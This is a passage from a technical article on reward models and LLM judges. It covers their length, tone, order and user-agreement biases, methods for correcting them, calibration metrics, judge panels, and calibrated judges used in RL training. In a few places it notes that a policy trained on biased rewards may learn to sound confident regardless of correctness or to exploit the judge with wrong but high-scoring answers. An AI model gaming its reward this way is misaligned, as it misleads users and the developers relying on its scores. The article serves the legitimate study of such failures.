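| Order of options | Gap in accuracy between listing the correct option first and last | 4.4 to 24.3 points | 37.2 points |
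| Agreement with the user | Share of verdicts that follow the user's wrong suggestion | 24% to 58% | 63% |
| Resemblance to one model's writing | Average strength of the correlation with the score | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.10 |

**Length.** For each of a set of school-level maths problems, the researchers took a correct solution and a wrong one, each about 180 words long, and had a language model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. DeBERTa, an older reward model, scored the long solutions higher, as expected. The recent models scored them lower. The AllenAI model, for example, ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 81.2% of pairs when it was concise and in 56.2% when it was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data went too far.

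On RewardBench 2, however, the same AllenAI model's scores rise with length (correlation 0.37). The two findings are compatible because longer answers on that test may also be better or differ in other ways, and a simple correlation doesn't separate those differences from the effect of length. The controlled test holds the solution's correctness fixed. An evaluator who had only the correlation might correct the bias in the wrong direction.

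**Formatting.** RM-Bench gives the best measure of formatting bias, although its published scores combine formatting with length. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is 42 points less accurate when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style than when the correct answer does. Comparing the detailed plain answers with the Markdown ones comes closer to isolating formatting, but the Markdown versions of correct answers are also longer, by 44% in maths, 20% in chat and 6% in code. The code pairs therefore isolate formatting best.

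**Confident tone.** Each answer in this test began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across the five models when only the correct answer was hedged. A hedged correct answer should score above a confident wrong one, although a grader can reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it is right.

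A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't favour an answer for being shown first or second, as a judge can. But it can respond to the order of options within the question. Fein and colleagues listed four options in a sentence and moved the correct one from first to last. This changed the accuracy of Skywork's eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 24.3 points on the maths questions but had no effect on the same model on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, so a result from one subject may not hold in another.

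**Agreement with the user.** The researchers kept only questions on which the reward model gave the correct option its highest score, then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, even the best model gave it the top score 24% of the time, and the AllenAI model did so 58% of the time. Some of these changes may reflect unstable scores rather than deference to the user. When the user suggested the correct answer, the Skywork Llama model stopped giving it the top score on 11% of questions. Testing both correct and wrong suggestions helps to separate the two effects.

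**Own or related outputs.** *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, measures a grader's preference for its own answers by taking the share of pairs in which it picks its own answer and subtracting the share in which the label favours that answer. If a grader picks its own answer in 56% of pairs and the label favours that answer in 50%, the bias is 6 points. The paper concludes that this bias is not a major source of error on its pairs. On JudgeBench, the rough calculation given earlier suggested that judges lose about 8 points on their own answers. Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so the loss comes from judges missing the kinds of mistake they make themselves, rather than from choosing their own answers over another model's.

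A reward model may also favour the style of a particular family of language models. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1 in either direction, but each reward model had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with at least one language model. At that level, style would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. The test doesn't control for quality, so the correlation could partly be because some models write better answers.

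These tests measure errors against an answer key, without human verdicts. People may also be swayed by a confident tone or by a suggestion in the question, so the figures in the table could overstate how much more biased reward models are than people.

### Attempts to remove the biases

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining the reward model. For length, they ran long and short versions of the same correct answers through the model and averaged its internal states for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to unit length, gives a direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction from each internal state h before calculating the reward:

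h′ = h − (p · h) p.

This worked well on the recent models' bias against long answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on concise ones stayed about the same. DeBERTa had ranked long correct solutions well only because of their length, so its accuracy on them fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise ones.

Removing a direction for hedging reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to nearly zero. But when the recent models could identify the correct answer, the change reduced how often they scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one, from nearly always to about 55% to 77% of the time. Applying the corrections for length, hedging and order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

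Removing the length direction had a much smaller effect on selection than on the biased pairs. It raised the average share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each maths problem. Answers sampled from one policy usually differ less in length than those in a controlled test, which are made to differ greatly.

The method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user. On the maths questions, applying it made the AllenAI model follow helpful suggestions 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%, and harmful ones 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%. The same internal direction seems to carry both useful information and the bias. Fein and colleagues also don't expect a single direction to be enough to remove the sensitivity to particular models' styles, because that sensitivity depends on the question.

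Liu, Miao and colleagues edit only the final layer of the reward model. Their method learns a correction for each of several attributes, then chooses which corrections to apply to a new dataset without using its labels. Combining corrections raised average Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for a method that retrains the model. On the selected Chatbot Arena pairs, agreement with voters rose by 18 points. Voters chose the shorter answer in every one of these pairs, so any shift towards short answers would raise agreement, which makes the gain less impressive.

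Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model. They estimated how each pair affects the loss on RM-Bench's three difficulty levels, then chose weights that should raise the Hard score while lowering the Easy one.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |

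The Hard score rose by 14 points and the Easy score fell by 14. The new model relies less on style, but it isn't better at detecting errors, as the small fall on Normal pairs shows. The researchers also used RM-Bench to help set the weights, so it is no longer an independent test. The score on RewardBench 2, which they used only as a check, fell slightly. For training, a less biased reward model with the same overall accuracy may still be preferable, because its remaining errors are less likely to push the policy in one direction.

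Correcting one bias can make another matter more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length is most likely to push training toward agreement with the user and expressed confidence instead. It also cites work in which two ways of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions that call for a longer answer. Scoring each quality separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nemotron returns one score for correctness and another for verbosity, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety questions. After any correction, the evaluator should repeat all the bias tests, including those for biases that the correction did not target.

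### Are better reward models less biased?

A high score on a general test doesn't guarantee a small bias. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the model that leads RewardBench 2 lost 27.1 points when the correct answer was hedged, while DeBERTa lost 9.4. DeBERTa was close to guessing on many of these questions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examines the question across 24 models for a different kind of bias, social stereotypes. The researchers compared each model's score on the first RewardBench with its verdicts on sentences about social groups. One of their tests, StereoSet, pairs a stereotypical continuation of a short text with an anti-stereotypical one. Neither is correct, so they measured only how often a model prefers each.

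| Measure | Rank correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral and ethical questions | 0.80 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about race | 0.56 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about religion | 0.52 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about gender | −0.37 (could be chance) |
| Size of gender bias on a second test, WinoGender | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Better models were therefore more accurate where a label existed and less likely to prefer some stereotypes, though not others. The correlations for race and religion disappear when the researchers compare models only within the same family, so they may reflect the choice of base model rather than quality. With 24 models, many of which share a base model or training data, the researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

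Biases in opposite directions also cancelled out in the averages. One Skywork model preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence in 36% of StereoSet pairs about gender and 60% of those about religion, but in about 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral. Biases that affect how solutions are ranked can cancel out in the same way. A grader that favours long answers in maths and short ones in chat could show no length bias overall, so the evaluator should report each bias by domain.

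The study also shows that a model that avoids stereotypes can end up preferring irrelevant text. Given a stereotypical sentence that followed from the context and an irrelevant one, four of the five models that the researchers examined closely chose the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time, but only about 13% of the time when the prompt explicitly told it to continue the text. A bias measured with one prompt may be much smaller with another, so evaluators should use the prompt format they plan to use in training.

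### Whether people are a good reference

Comparing graders with people is most justified where no answer key exists. Frick and colleagues included 16,038 human votes in PPE alongside its correctness pairs. The votes come from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, who compared answers by 20 language models in more than 121 languages. The researchers first drew 50,000 comparisons so that each model appeared about equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and sampled the final set from the rest. The final set includes 2,564 maths questions.

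They argue that votes from thousands of people depend less on one person's taste than labels from a few experts do, and avoid the biases of a language-model judge. The questions also come from real users. Since the website keeps collecting votes, researchers can replace the set when language models change or when graders may have trained on it.

PPE compares graders with these votes in several ways. One is accuracy, the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the grader agrees with the voter. Other measures use the grader's verdicts to rank the 20 language models and compare that ranking with the voters'. As with the average marks for proofs, a ranking can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because scattered errors average out. A bias that consistently favours the same models can still distort the ranking.

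Votes can be a poor reference because people often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks a hard maths question may not know the answer, and may vote for the clearer explanation. Frick and colleagues assume for their correctness pairs that expert humans would always prefer the correct answer, but voters on a public website aren't selected for expertise. Voters may also have good reason to prefer an incorrect answer, since a solution with a small slip may teach them more than a correct answer with no explanation.

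People also share some of the biases that evaluators want to detect. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across public preference sets, and reward models trained on such data favored length more strongly than the data did. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that a simple preference for longer answers reproduces 57.1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, and reports that annotators tend to reward answers that agree with the user. A grader with the same preferences would agree with voters more often without being any better at finding errors.

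Each vote in PPE comes from the person who asked the question, so we can't tell from the dataset how often a second person would agree. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, a grader that agrees with voters on 72% is close to human level, but if they agree on 90%, the same grader is far below human level. Estimating how often people agree requires at least two independent verdicts on each pair in a sample, preferably from people who know the subject.

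For solutions with a checkable answer, the evaluator should use the answer key to determine which one is correct, and human verdicts to estimate how much of a grader's drop in accuracy is due to difficulty. For open-ended questions, the evaluator can fit the same regression, without the correctness term, to the grader's verdicts and to human votes, then compare the weights on length or tone. This reveals preferences that are stronger in the grader than in people, but not biases that both have to the same degree. To detect those, the evaluator also needs some pairs that differ only in the suspected feature, or whose correct answer experts have established independently.

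## Calibrating scores on held-out labels

A grader can rank answers well even when its scores are a poor guide to how likely each answer is to be correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor passed scores from a second-generation Skywork reward model through the logistic function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Read as probabilities, the results were about 0.90 on a set of PPE answers of which only 47% were correct.

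Calibration converts a reward model's scores into probabilities that answers are correct, using labelled answers that the model did not train on. The evaluator records each answer's score and whether it is correct, then fits a function from scores to the observed frequency of correct answers. A developer needs these probabilities to compare answers to different questions, or to accept only answers that are likely enough to be right.

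The labels have to match the intended use. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the probability that A beats B. Fitting it to labelled pairs gives the probability that A is the correct answer, assuming exactly one of the two is correct. To estimate the probability that A is correct on its own, the evaluator has to fit the scores to labelled single answers. Some papers use "calibration" in another sense. *InfAlign* (2024) uses it for a transformation that spreads a policy's rewards evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever share of the policy's answers is correct.

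### Measuring calibration

Let p be the stated probability that an answer is correct, and let z be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Two common measures average a penalty over all answers:

Brier score = mean of (p − z)²

log-loss = mean of −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)].

Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. For the Brier score this takes one line. If answers with a certain score are correct with probability q, the expected penalty for stating p is

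q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p = q, and calibration can remove it. The second term depends on how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is small when q is near 0 or 1 and reaches 0.25 when q is 0.5.

Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model assigns a wrong answer a 0.999 probability of being correct, the log-loss is 6.9, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The corresponding Brier scores are about 1 and 0.25. A few confident mistakes can dominate an average log-loss, so evaluators often restrict probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

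Expected calibration error (ECE) is easier to read. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − mean probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0.07 means that the probabilities are off by 7 percentage points on average. But a grader can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing right from wrong at all. Suppose 40% of a set of answers are correct, and three graders judge them. The first states 0.4 for every answer. The second states 0.7 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest, and both figures match the true frequencies. The third separates the answers in the same way but states 0.95 instead of 0.7.

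| Grader | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.4 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Informative and calibrated | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| Informative but overconfident | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.630 |

On expected calibration error (ECE), the useless constant grader ties with the best grader and beats the overconfident one. It ranks last on the other two measures. Calibration can make the overconfident grader match the best one, but it cannot improve the constant grader.

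Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated two judges on 100 labelled PPE answers each time and tested them on others. The judges' ECEs were almost equal, at 0.058 and 0.059, but their Brier scores differed more, at 0.184 and 0.222. Assigning every answer a probability of 0.47 would give a Brier score of about 0.249, so the second judge's probabilities were only a little better than a constant.

ECE values from different papers may not be comparable. Some papers bin the probability that an answer is correct, while *Calibrate, Don't Curate* bins the judge's confidence in whichever verdict it gave, which is always at least 0.5.

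### Four calibration methods

The methods below start from a raw probability p. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling use its log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which the sigmoid function σ converts back to a probability. For a scalar reward model, the raw score can replace logit(p). The label counts are rough guides.

| Method | Calibrated probability | Numbers to fit | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
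| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(p) / T) | 1 | A few dozen |
| Platt scaling | σ(a · logit(p) + b) | 2 | About 100 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a · log p + b · log(1 − p) + c) | 3 | 100 to a few hundred |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase fitted to the data | One per step | 1,000 or more |

Temperature scaling makes probabilities more or less extreme but leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct a judge that is too generous overall. Platt scaling adds the shift b, which can correct this. Beta calibration can also adjust the two ends of the range by different amounts, which helps when a judge is overconfident about correct answers but not about wrong ones. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. With few labels, the step function it fits follows chance variation in the sample.

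The number of labels in the rarer class matters more than the total, so a hundred labels are too few if only five of the answers are correct. Checking a calibration takes more labels than fitting one. An evaluator needs about 250 labeled answers scored near 0.8 just to confirm, to within 5 percentage points, that such answers are correct 80% of the time.

Two points are enough to calculate a Platt fit by hand. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time when its raw probability is 0.95, and 30% of the time when it is 0.50.

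| Raw probability | Its log-odds | True frequency | Its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.85 |

The second row gives b = −0.85. The first row then gives 2.94a − 0.85 = 1.10, so a is about 0.66. A raw probability of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, which become 0.66 × 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.07, or a probability of about 0.52. An answer that the judge scored highly is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right. The slope below 1 shows that the judge is overconfident, and the negative shift shows that it tends to score answers too high. With real data, the evaluator chooses the a and b that minimise log-loss over all labelled answers.

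### What calibration can't repair

Each of these methods normally produces an increasing map of a single score, which can't correct a wrong ranking. If the grader gives a wrong answer the score s and a correct one the lower score t, then g(s) > g(t) for any strictly increasing function g, so the wrong answer still ranks higher. Because such a function preserves the order of every pair, it doesn't change pairwise accuracy, AUROC or the answer that best-of-N selects. Isotonic regression can turn different scores into ties but can't reverse their order. Beta calibration is increasing only if a is positive and b negative (one of them may be zero), so the evaluator should impose this condition on the fit.

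The proof also applies to answers to different questions. In the earlier invented example comparing ranking metrics, a wrong answer to question 2 scored 4.2 and the correct answer to question 3 scored −0.5. No increasing function of the score can give the correct answer the higher probability. Calibration makes Bradley-Terry scores right on average over a set of questions, but the probabilities for each question can still be far off if the general level of the scores varies between questions.

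An increasing map changes the sizes of the rewards, which affects training. For example, we can apply the Platt fit above to three answers with raw probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50.

| Raw probability | Advantage from raw scores | Calibrated probability | Advantage after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.20 | 0.75 | +0.23 |
| 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.30 | −0.22 |

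The advantages here are the scores minus their mean, as in the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Although the raw and calibrated scores rank the answers in the same order, training on the raw scores makes the middle answer slightly more probable, while training on the calibrated ones makes it slightly less probable. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) also starts from the observation that any increasing transformation of a reward preserves the preferred order, and studies which transformation makes training work best.

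### Averaging over option orders

To change the ranking, a correction has to use information besides the original score, such as a second score from the same judge. A judge that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" may give a different probability when the options are swapped, so evaluators ask in both orders and average the results, as they do with pairs of answers.

Suppose answer X scores 0.80 when the option "correct" is listed first and 0.50 when it is listed second, while answer Y scores 0.72 and 0.70. X ranks higher in the first order, but Y has the higher average, 0.71 to 0.65. If the order of the options shifted the log-odds of every answer equally, averaging would not change the ranking. Averaging helps because some answers are more sensitive to the order than others.

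Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how much this matters for two judges built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. The "softmax judge" uses the model's ordinary next-word probabilities for the option letters, while the decision model has an extra output layer trained to choose between options. Without averaging, the softmax judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on PPE and 8.8 on RM-Bench, while the decision model lost at most 0.8. The judges graded PPE answers one at a time, so part of the loss there may come from probabilities crossing 0.5 without changing the ranking.

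Averaging over both answer orders doubles the number of judge calls. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* avoids this for the judges it added by randomising the order of the two answers in each pair and asking once. Over many pairs, this stops the judge's position bias from favouring correct or wrong answers, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

### Adjusting for length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

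score = quality + bonus(length).

The length bonus is estimated as the average score of answers of similar length, then subtracted from each answer's score. Suppose answers of about 2,000 characters score 3.0 on average and answers of about 800 characters score 1.6. A long wrong answer that scores 3.2 is 0.2 above the average for its length, and a short correct answer that scores 2.4 is 0.8 above, so the correct answer ranks higher after the adjustment.

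The size of the neighbourhood is hard to choose because a narrow one contains too few answers and the bonus varies within a wide one. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a local regression, which fits a straight line around each length, gives the nearest answers the most weight, and refits with less weight on outliers. The regression took 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers.

The method needs no correctness labels. On the first RewardBench, the researchers fitted it to all 5,970 answers in the 2,985 pairs, and the average score of 33 reward models rose by 3.11 points. The models with the strongest length preference gained most. The researchers also used adjusted scores to choose training pairs for four combinations of language model and reward model. In all four, the trained model won more comparisons on a chatbot test that controls for length.

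All this assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. That is false for PPE's short programs, where the shorter program is correct in up to 69% of pairs. Subtracting the average score for each length there would remove a real clue to correctness. The adjustment can also make a bias worse. For the AllenAI reward model, whose scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, it would add to the existing penalty on long correct solutions.

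With labels, the evaluator can estimate the effect of length from correctness instead of assuming it away. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* gives a general form of Platt scaling with extra features. With length as the only feature, it is

calibrated log-odds = a · logit(p) + d · length + b.

If long answers are correct less often than short ones with the same score, the length coefficient d is negative and the fit corrects for the long answers' inflated scores. Adjusting for length works well for selecting among existing answers but is riskier in training, because a positive d would reward the policy for padding its answers. A developer who finds a positive d should therefore leave the length term out of the reward.

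### Combining graders

Combining scores from several reward models can also correct ranking errors, provided the scores are on a common scale. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* combines reward models that measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding raw scores lets a very high score on one quality make up for a failure on the other. The paper instead subtracts a reference score from each reward, applies the log-sigmoid function, and adds the results.

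If one answer scores 6 and −1 on two qualities and another scores 2 on both, the raw totals are 5 and 4, so the lopsided answer ranks higher. With a reference score of 0, applying log σ to each score before adding gives totals of −1.32 and −0.25, so the balanced answer ranks higher. The function log σ(r) levels off near zero for high r, so raising a score from 2 to 6 adds only about 0.12. If the two σ values are independent probabilities of meeting each requirement, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of meeting both.

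When several judges answer the same question about a pair, the natural weight for each vote is log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the judge's accuracy on labelled data. In the invented example below, three of four judges vote for answer B.

| Judge's accuracy | Vote | Weight | Contribution to A's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | A | 1.39 | +1.39 |
| 60% | B | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 60% | B | 0.41 | −0.41 |
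| 30% | B | −0.85 | +0.85 |

The total is 1.42, which gives A a probability of 0.81 despite the three votes against it. The last judge is wrong so often that its vote for B counts as evidence for A. A judge that is right exactly half the time gets no weight.

This formula assumes that the judges err independently given the correct answer. If several judges share a base model, the formula counts one mistake several times and the combined probability becomes too extreme. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* applied a version of it to 38 judges on JudgeBench. The combined probability was at least 0.9 for one of the two answers in 87% of pairs, but that answer was correct in only 78% of those pairs. The log-loss was 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from assigning 0.5 to every answer, so a combined probability needs its own calibration.

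### Full panels and pruned panels

*Calibrate, Don't Curate*, published in May 2026, asks whether an evaluator should drop the weaker judges before combining the rest. It compares panels with the following procedure:

1. Weight each judge's vote by its accuracy on the calibration half of the data, and combine the votes into one probability.
2. Correct this probability with Platt scaling.
3. Apply beta calibration, with a penalty that keeps the fit close to leaving the probabilities unchanged.
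4. If required, convert the probability into a set of verdicts (A, B or both) that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The paper repeats this for 100 random half-and-half splits of each test set. LLMBar, one of the test sets, contains pairs of answers to instructions.

| Test set | Judges in full panel | Log-loss, full panel | Log-loss, five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
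| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Before calibration, keeping only the most accurate judges worked better than using the full panel. On JudgeBench, the top three judges were right on 80.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After calibration, the full panel had the lower log-loss in every comparison except the one with the ten best judges on LLMBar. The paper concludes that an evaluator with calibration labels shouldn't discard judges for low accuracy alone.

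In theory, adding a judge can't make a perfectly fitted combination worse, because the combination could always ignore the new votes. The paper states this result for independent judges, but the proof doesn't use their independence. The voting weights and the paper's bound on how fast errors fall as the panel grows do require it. The paper also tested a panel with only one judge from each of nine model families on JudgeBench, to see whether related judges were distorting the comparison. The full panel still did better, with a log-loss of 0.0157 against 0.0185.

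The calibrated figures, however, are implausibly high. In one table, beta calibration raises accuracy on JudgeBench from 74.1% to 99.9%. Step 3 receives only the combined probability, so it must treat pairs with the same probability alike. If more than a fifth of the panel's most confident verdicts are wrong, no function of that probability can identify the wrong ones.

The most likely explanation, inferred from the published numbers, is that the data recorded each vote as right or wrong, which would make the label 1 for every pair. A calibrator could then ignore the judges and always output 0.999, which would give 100% accuracy and a log-loss of 0.001. The paper reports exactly 0.001 on all four test sets for isotonic regression and for beta calibration without its penalty, and attributes this to overfitting. If the explanation above is right, the differences in the table show how close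 each fit came to a constant and aren't evidence that weak judges help. The same applies to the paper's finding that beta calibration starts to work at about 30 labels.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which answer in each pair is A and including a constant prediction among the methods compared. With half the labels on each side, no constant can score below 0.69. The evaluator can then use their own data to decide whether to keep weak judges, rather than rely on the theory, which assumes perfectly fitted weights. With a hundred labels and dozens of related judges, the weights will be far from perfect.

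### Training a policy with a calibrated judge

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a calibrated judge can replace the answer key in reinforcement learning. Their judge is the decision model described above, from their own company, FuturixAI. It estimates the probability that a final answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. They average its probability over both option orders and apply a Platt fit with a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turns a raw 0.80 into 0.71 and a raw 0.50 into 0.36.

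The fit used 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems in PPE. Four models other than the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote these answers. (The figure of about a hundred labels in the paper's abstract comes from tests on fixed data.) The two parameters then stayed frozen while the policy trained for 100 steps on 5,584 maths problems. The researchers changed only the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
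|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random, 0 or 1 with equal chance | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge, calibrated on the same labels | 75.5% |
| Decision model, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is an important control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at maths even when the rewards are random. Here, random rewards added 0.65 points, which is within the noise. The decision model beat the random reward by 4 points (95% interval 2.05 to 6.05), so the gain came from what the judge rewarded.

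The comparison with the answer key is less precise than the nearly equal scores suggest, with an interval from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. The 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge could also be chance. These intervals account for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs, and each reward had only one run. Even testing the same half-trained policy twice gave 73.9% and 74.85%.

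Since the training problems had known answers, the researchers could check the rewards on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during each run.

| Measured on the policy's own answers | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Mean reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The decision model's calibration error is about half the softmax judge's. Both judges had the same calibration labels and procedure, so the difference comes from how each one produces its probabilities. No run used uncalibrated scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration contributed to the gain. It may have contributed little for the decision model, whose Platt slope is close to 1. The fit therefore mostly shifts the log-odds down, and GRPO removes part of that shift when it subtracts the group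 mean.

The last row of the table shows that both judges were too cautious throughout. This probably follows from the calibration set, in which only 36% of the answers were correct. The policy could already solve 72% of MATH500 before training. If correct answers keep the same spread of scores, and wrong ones do too, a change in the share of correct answers from π₀ to π₁ moves the right log-odds for every score by

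logit(π₁) − logit(π₀).

Going from 36% to 70% adds 1.42, so an answer calibrated at 0.50 should have 0.81.

On hard problems, the error was in the opposite direction. In a second set of runs, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the policy's answers a mean probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. By the formula, a drop in the share correct from 36% to 17% subtracts 1.01 from the log-odds, so a probability of 0.50 should become 0.27. The judge's probabilities stayed too high because the fitted parameters were frozen.

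The policy still improved in this run, from 72.2% to 74.1% on MATH500 after 50 steps, but training with the answer key raised it to 75.3%. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to the overconfidence, but the reward in this run also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error, which makes the cause harder to isolate. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0, and some of the 0.41 was partial credit. The 1.2-point difference between the two policies is also within the noise.

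The paper also tested the frozen maths calibration on other subjects in PPE, without any training. The table gives the ECE in each case.

| Subject | Decision model: raw | With maths fit | Refitted on 100 labels | Softmax judge: raw | With maths fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College-level questions | 0.096 | 0.074 | | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instruction following | 0.086 | 0.075 | | 0.199 | 0.300 |
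| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programs | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The calibration fitted on maths helped the decision model in all four subjects but harmed the softmax judge in all four, so a calibration that transfers for one judge may not transfer for another. Programs remained the weakest subject. Of the programs the decision model scored above 0.9 before calibration, only 74% were correct. Refitting on a hundred labelled programs removed over a third of the remaining error.

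Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that their reward is most useful for problems that have no reference answer. All their training problems had one, so the claim is an extrapolation. The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy and can probably solve many of the problems itself. That advantage disappears when a developer trains a model as strong as the judge. The researchers have an interest in the judge's success, so independent runs with other policies and several random seeds would be stronger evidence than further results from the same company. FuturixAI has published the decision model, which makes such runs possible.

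### When to refit

The first fit should use the policy's answers to the questions it will train on. If those questions have no reference answers, experts can label one or two hundred of the policy's answers. Using labels from easier questions because they have an answer key would repeat the mistake of the hard-problem run.

After that, whether to refit depends on how much the policy's answers have changed. If training raises a policy's accuracy from 30% to 60%, the formula above adds 1.25 to the log-odds, so an answer calibrated at 0.50 should now get 0.78. The formula can't replace new labels, because a policy that learns to exploit the judge produces wrong answers with unusually high scores, and the calibrated values should then be lowered instead.

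The developer can check calibration by labelling a fresh random sample of the policy's answers at intervals and comparing the mean probability with the share correct. The standard error of the difference is at most about √(Brier score / n), where n is the number of labels. With a Brier score of 0.077 and 200 labels, the 95% interval is about ±0.04, which is narrow enough to detect a gap like the 0.11 on hard problems. If the probabilities are too high or too low by a similar amount everywhere, refitting b alone is enough and needs fewer labels than a full fit. The developer should also refit after changing the mix of questions, the judge's prompt or the judge itself.

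A hosted judge can change without the developer's knowledge. Jiang and Ferraro (2026) checked for this in *SCRIBE*, a method for training models that use tools, by scoring 20 fixed items for each type of task five times during training. Only two items received different scores. This check detects changes in the judge but not in the policy, because a frozen judge will always give the fixed items the same scores, even after the policy's new answers have made the judge's probabilities wrong.

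Jiang and Ferraro also update the judge's rubrics every 1,000 steps to match the policy's current ways of reasoning. They calibrate the judge's 0-to-3 scores with a table of how often each score went with a correct result. New rubrics can make an old table obsolete, so a rubric update is a natural time to refit it.

Refitting can also be part of the training loop. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the scores a judge will give its answers. After each round of reinforcement learning, they retrain the predictions on the judge's scores for the latest answers, because the old predictions describe answers the model no longer writes. The predictions reproduce any mistakes in the judge's scores, so a grader of correctness needs fresh labels from a source other than the judge.

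The developer can use the same fresh labels to check whether refitting is worth doing. If AUROC within a question has not fallen, new values of a and b will make the probabilities accurate again. If it has fallen, the grader ranks the policy's answers less well than before, and the developer needs a better grader or one of the corrections that can change the order.

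## Measuring and correcting a grader's error rates before training

Some training runs use only a pass or fail as the reward. A verifier returns one directly, and a developer can turn a reward model into a pass-or-fail grader by accepting every answer that scores above a threshold. A grader's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

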